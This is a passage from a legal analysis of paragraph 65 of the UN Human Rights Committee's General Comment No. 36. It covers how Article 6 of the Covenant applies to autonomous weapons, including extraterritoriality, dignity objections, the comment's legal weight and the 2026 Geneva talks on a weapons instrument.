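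This matters under Article 6 because states must investigate potentially unlawful killings, normally through a criminal investigation. They must also try to establish why their forces targeted a particular person. If no one can reconstruct why a weapon fired, the state may be unable to carry out that duty, and an attack that complied with humanitarian law could still lead to a violation of Article 6. Heyns saw a possible advantage in robots because engineers can program them to leave a digital trail, which investigators rarely get from soldiers. But Shany expects the decisions of military AI to become harder to understand as it becomes more sophisticated. If so, even a complete log might show what the weapon did without explaining why.

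The Committee also says in paragraph 64 that states "should, in general, disclose" their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify targets. Several governments had objected that they could not disclose specific targeting decisions during large-scale hostilities, and Shany at first proposed "where possible". Mauro Politi warned that that phrase would exclude weapons controlled by artificial intelligence, and the Committee chose the firmer wording.

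### People outside the state's territory

The Committee extends Article 6 to people abroad if a state's military or other activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". A state must also take measures to ensure that companies based on its territory act consistently with Article 6 when their activities have such effects abroad. A government could therefore have duties if it sends an autonomous weapon across a border or if its manufacturers export one.

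Several governments objected, as the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) shows. France and Norway said the Committee was going further than the European Court of Human Rights. Canada wanted more deference to the sovereignty of other states. The United States opposed any application of the Covenant abroad. Under Article 2, a state owes Covenant rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States argues that a person must meet both conditions, while the Committee treats either one as enough.

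The word "and" supports the American reading. Heyns and Shany defend the Committee's approach, arguing that a narrower one leaves gaps in protection. They note that the Committee had already applied its approach to American drone strikes in 2014.

If the gun hits someone on the state's own side of the border, the Covenant applies on both readings, but if it hits someone a few metres beyond the border, the Covenant applies only on the Committee's reading. For the United States, the objection removes much of what paragraph 65 would add, because the missing weapons review matters most for weapons that American forces would use overseas, and the United States says the Covenant does not protect the people those weapons endanger.

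### Compassion, judgement and dignity

Shany treats compassion and judgement, the two qualities that the Committee found lacking, as separate concerns. Judgement is about applying the law correctly, for example when weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Compassion is about restraint that the law does not demand, such as using non-lethal weapons against child soldiers or sparing troops who are withdrawing and unlikely to return.

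Heyns had raised both doubts in 2013, though he conceded that people are fallible too. His deeper objection was based on dignity. In passages that Human Rights Watch quotes, he argued that a human being must make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not have power over life and death. In 2017 he added that a person who dies as a result of an algorithm's calculations has been reduced to digits.

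Human Rights Watch develops this into a case for prohibition. It argues that a machine cannot value a human life or feel the compassion that makes people reluctant to kill, and that developers reduce future victims to data points long before an attack. These dignity objections concern how the decision to kill is made, so in its view they would remain even if the weapon never hit the wrong person. It also argues that machines are unlikely ever to match human judgement in policing or war. Better technology could prove that forecast wrong without affecting the dignity objections.

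Human Rights Watch concedes that the right to life does not require compassion as such. The law requires force to be proportionate, and compassion helps people to meet that requirement. An officer who feels nothing for a suspect but uses no more force than necessary has not violated Article 6.

Shany replies that machines also lack fear and hatred, which sometimes lead people to commit war crimes. The UN Human Rights Committee's record from April 2018 shows him telling members this, and adding that autonomous weapons can be more precise than traditional ones and that their judgement in many areas is no worse than a human's. In his 2024 article he also says that programmers could make a weapon imitate compassion, for instance by ruling out lethal force against children in all circumstances. Heyns had accepted part of this in 2013, and added that a robot could hold its fire until someone shot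 at it.

This is a strong answer to the claim that machines will necessarily kill more people unlawfully, but it does not answer the dignity argument, nor does Shany claim that it does. He writes that there appears to be no satisfactory technical solution to the problems of handing such decisions to machines, and that one could argue autonomous weapons are on their face incompatible with a right to life with dignity. But he points out that militaries already use torpedoes, which people barely control after launch, and choose targets for drone strikes from patterns in data. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity has to explain why those practices are different, or object to them too.

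### All autonomous weapons or only some

The phrase about compassion and judgement may describe all autonomous weapons, in which case the condition covers them all. Or it may describe only some of them, in which case a government could argue that the condition does not apply to its own weapon because the weapon has adequate judgement or a human supervisor supplies it.

The broader reading is more convincing. The Committee wrote "human" compassion, which a machine can imitate but not possess. Shany spoke in the debate as if all such systems lacked it, and he supported dropping the word "fully" to cover more weapons. Adding a human supervisor does not easily solve the problem either. Shany warns that people tend to defer to computers, so human control over a sophisticated weapon may be nominal.

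A government would gain little if the narrower reading were accepted. The condition would not apply to it, but it would still have to consider the weapon's effect on the right to life, and Article 6 would still apply to every person the weapon killed.

The broader reading is awkward because, if every autonomous weapon lacks human compassion and that lack were enough to violate Article 6, no such weapon could meet the condition and the word "unless" would be pointless. The Committee must therefore have meant the phrase about compassion as a reason for caution, not as a legal test. A state need not show that its weapon is compassionate, but it must show that the weapon's use would not kill arbitrarily. If the dignity argument is right, no state could show that for a weapon that selects people as targets.

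## Legal weight and later use

Under Article 40 of the Covenant, the Committee may send states "such general comments as it may consider appropriate", and states may reply with observations. The article does not oblige states to follow a general comment. A state that disregards paragraph 65 therefore breaks the Covenant only if its conduct violates Article 6 itself. The paragraph's legal weight depends on how far courts and governments accept the Committee's reading of Article 6.

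### How much weight courts give the Committee

The leading case concerned Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo detained in 1995 and 1996 and then expelled. Guinea took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled on the merits in November 2010. One issue was Article 13 of the Covenant, which requires an expulsion to be "in accordance with law". The Court held that obeying domestic law was not enough, because that law must itself be compatible with the Covenant and the expulsion must not be arbitrary. It found that the Human Rights Committee and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights supported this reading.

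The Court said it was "in no way obliged" to follow the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but should "ascribe great weight" to it, because states had created the Committee as an independent body specifically to supervise the treaty. It wanted the law to be clear and consistent for the individuals who hold rights under the treaty and the states bound by it.

The Court gives the Committee's interpretations great weight but does not defer to them. In Diallo, it worked out its own interpretation and used the Committee's to confirm it. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the Court declined to follow another treaty body, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, on whether "national origin" includes a person's current nationality.

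Diallo also provides less support for relying on paragraph 65 than on most of General Comment No. 36. The Court stressed that the Committee had built up considerable case law through individual complaints and general comments, and the Committee had decided a complaint about expulsion. But the Committee had no case law on autonomous weapons, as Iwasawa pointed out in 2018. A court could give great weight to the Committee's account of arbitrary killing, which rests on decades of practice, and less to its advice on developing weapons.

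The Court has also drawn on the work of human rights bodies in advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from UN bodies and do not bind states. In its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, it relied on the Committee's practice in concluding that the Covenant applies where a state exercises jurisdiction abroad. This conclusion counts against the American position that the Covenant does not apply outside a state's territory, but it does not settle whether the Committee was right to go further in No. 36 and cover people abroad whose lives a state's activities foreseeably affect.

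In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice used findings of UN human rights bodies to discuss how climate change threatens the right to life. *Human Rights in the ICJ's Climate Opinion*, a commentary on the Columbia Law School website, concludes that the Court affirmed a rights-based approach but did not go far beyond existing case law.

In its opinion of 21 May 2026, the Court held by ten votes to four that a 1948 labour convention protects the right to strike, although the convention never mentions strikes. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but questions how the Court dealt with treaty interpretation and state consent. The Court's opinion weakens any argument that the Committee could not discuss weapons simply because Article 6 does not mention them. But it concerned a right that workers' organisations use routinely,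 and it does not show that every detail an expert body adds to a treaty is sound.

*Giving due consideration* examines the idea that states must at least consider the findings of UN treaty bodies. It describes the legal basis of this duty as contested, and reports that national courts engage with these findings very differently from country to country and even from judge to judge.

### What a state's silence means

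The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, addressed the question in 2018, the year the Committee adopted General Comment No. 36. Its conclusions, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, deal with how states' later conduct affects a treaty's meaning. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning.

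Under Conclusion 13, statements by expert treaty bodies such as the Committee may prompt or refer to state practice that counts in interpreting a treaty, though they are not state practice themselves. If governments refused to field autonomous weapons until they had checked them against Article 6, and did so because they thought the Covenant required it, their conduct could strengthen the Committee's reading.

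However, the Commission added that a party's silence "shall not be presumed" to mean that it accepts a treaty body's interpretation. A government that never objected to paragraph 65 has not agreed to it just by staying silent, so a campaigner who wants to show agreement needs evidence of what states have done or said.

The Committee had wanted clearer recognition of treaty bodies' pronouncements, which its Chair requested in a letter of 4 April 2017 mentioned in a record of the International Law Commission's debate. The Commission ended the conclusion with a saving clause that makes it "without prejudice" to the contribution these bodies make to interpreting their own treaties. The clause is compatible with the weight the Court recognised in Diallo but does not define how much weight that is.

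### Whether the Committee made new law

During the drafting, some governments objected that weapons were a matter for humanitarian law, and Iwasawa repeatedly warned his colleagues against creating obligations. The underlying objection is that states consented to Article 6, which forbids arbitrary killing, but not to a rule about what weapons they may build.

Heyns had replied that the last sentence only restated existing law. About the use of these weapons he was plainly right.

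The reply is weaker for weapons development, because building a prototype does not itself kill anyone and some states, including the United States, never accepted the rule on weapons reviews that the Committee cited. The Committee can answer that Article 6 also requires states to protect life from foreseeable threats, and that checking a weapon is easier before an army has bought thousands of them. This interpretation is reasonable, but a government can reject it and still accept that Article 6 governs the weapon's use.

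The objection has more force against the duty to consider a weapon's effect on life than against the condition on autonomous weapons. The Committee worded the condition as advice, but it regarded the duty as binding and extended it to the study and development of weapons.

### The Committee's prohibition at assemblies

The Committee returned to the subject less than two years later in General Comment No. 37 on peaceful assembly, which it adopted in July 2020 with Heyns as rapporteur. It wrote that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly" and defined them as systems that can use lethal force against participants "without meaningful human intervention" once deployed. For remotely controlled weapons, which have a human operator, it asked only for great caution and made the state fully responsible.

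This is the kind of ban that paragraph 65 is often mistaken for. It has no "unless", though it covers only one setting.

Members quickly agreed on the passage about autonomous weapons in a later draft general comment. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019) covers the whole discussion, held on 7 November 2019, in eight short paragraphs, whereas the last sentence of paragraph 65 had taken up much of an hour's debate. Heyns had inserted "meaningful" before "human intervention", presumably so that police could not comply by giving an officer a token role. Vasilka Sancin proposed changing "should never be used" to "shall never be used", and Heyns agreed. Gentian Zyberi was unsure which existing weapons belonged in the category. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019), the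 members accepted that such systems were not yet available but thought the text had to deal with them anyway.

Heyns told the meeting that the Committee was not well placed to give detailed guidance on questions such as who is accountable when a robot makes a mistake. Olivier de Frouville had made a similar argument in 2018 for deleting the last sentence of paragraph 65. This time the Committee adopted a much firmer rule despite its lack of expertise.

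The prohibition was probably easier to adopt because it covers only assemblies. The usual limits on police firearms apply there, and officers may never fire indiscriminately or use a gun just to disperse a crowd. The Committee did not have to consider an isolated front with no civilians, where an autonomous weapon might be lawful. The prohibition also holds when there is a war elsewhere in the country, because the Committee says that law enforcement rules still govern force at peaceful assemblies during armed conflict.

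The prohibition narrowed in one respect between the two readings. The 2019 draft covered systems able to use "lethal or less-lethal force", but the final text mentions only lethal force. The prohibition therefore does not cover a machine that fires tear gas at a crowd without human intervention, though police must still treat tear gas as a last resort and give a verbal warning first.

General Comment No. 37 echoes paragraph 65 of No. 36 but does not cite it, although both comments address autonomous weapons and share a main contributor. In the part on policing, the Committee cites No. 36 for the rules on firearms, on testing less-lethal weapons and on private security companies. For the ban on autonomous weapons at assemblies, it cites an older document, the joint report of February 2016, in which Heyns and another special rapporteur recommended a prohibition.

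Amnesty International had also raised the issue in its submission for the Committee's opening discussion, *The Right to Peaceful Assembly* (2019), which had separate sections on semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Heyns already favoured a prohibition in this setting, so it is hard to tell whether the submission made any difference.

A decision on an individual complaint could give paragraph 65 the case law it lacks. But the Committee can hear complaints only against states that have joined the Covenant's first Optional Protocol, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Japan have not. For those countries, it has to rely mainly on periodic reviews of their reports.

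### Citations and older arguments

The clearest citations of paragraph 65 come from people who helped to write it. Shany analyses it in his 2024 article on military AI, and he co-wrote the tribute to Heyns that describes the paragraph as a moratorium. These works explain the passage well, but they are not evidence that governments have adopted it.

Other texts that share ideas with the Committee's paragraph on autonomous weapons may not have been influenced by it, because many of those ideas are older. The African Commission called for meaningful human control over machines that select human targets in its own general comment on the right to life in 2015. The European Parliament called for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons in September 2018, a month before the Committee adopted No. 36. The 2025 report by Human Rights Watch builds on a 2014 report, *Shaking the Foundations*, which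 had already set out the human rights case against these weapons.

In October 2022, the Human Rights Council returned to the subject in resolution 51/22, which asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study the human rights implications of new military technology. Heyns had raised the issue of autonomous weapons with the Council nine years earlier, so its interest did not depend on paragraph 65.

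In December 2023, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons. The resolution affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to these weapons, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Like General Comment No. 36, it treats the right to life as relevant alongside the laws of war, but it does not make development of the weapons conditional on a finding that their use conforms with international law.

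By November 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, had gone further than the Committee. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Türk urged states to agree on binding rules and to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. These proposals are closer to the Red Cross's 2021 recommendations than to paragraph 65, because they would not allow a state to show that a weapon aimed at people is lawful.

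### The Geneva talks

Türk spoke as states gathered in Geneva for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. A group of government experts had finished its work there in September. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on the last day of the group's talks that US and Russian resistance put agreement in doubt. The group did adopt a report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

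The conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide whether to begin negotiating and whether the result should be binding. Edwards cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed. Halfway through the week, the group put the number in favour at 98. The lower figure probably counts only states taking part in the conference.

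A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank:

| Stage | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate | a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
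| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped in the last step. The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the Monday.

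Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, adds that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Their account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weaker evidence than what Russia and the United States did in the talks. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria favoured rules but made concessions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

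All seven states said to have resisted a new treaty are parties to the Covenant, so paragraph 65 is already addressed to them. Their opposition to a treaty does not affect their duties under Article 6.

The delegates also argued over whether existing law was adequate, as governments had when they commented on the Committee's draft in 2017. Under one version of the Geneva text, the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". The Committee had avoided the question by dropping its reference to a framework, but the Geneva delegates could not, because their task was to discuss one.

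Under the final decision, states will draw up the instrument within international humanitarian law, and government experts will report back in 2028. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies to armed conflict and not to ordinary policing, so an instrument under it is unlikely to regulate the border police of a country at peace. The Committee covered such police in both general comments.

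The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Because the mandate requires consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as governments did with the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.
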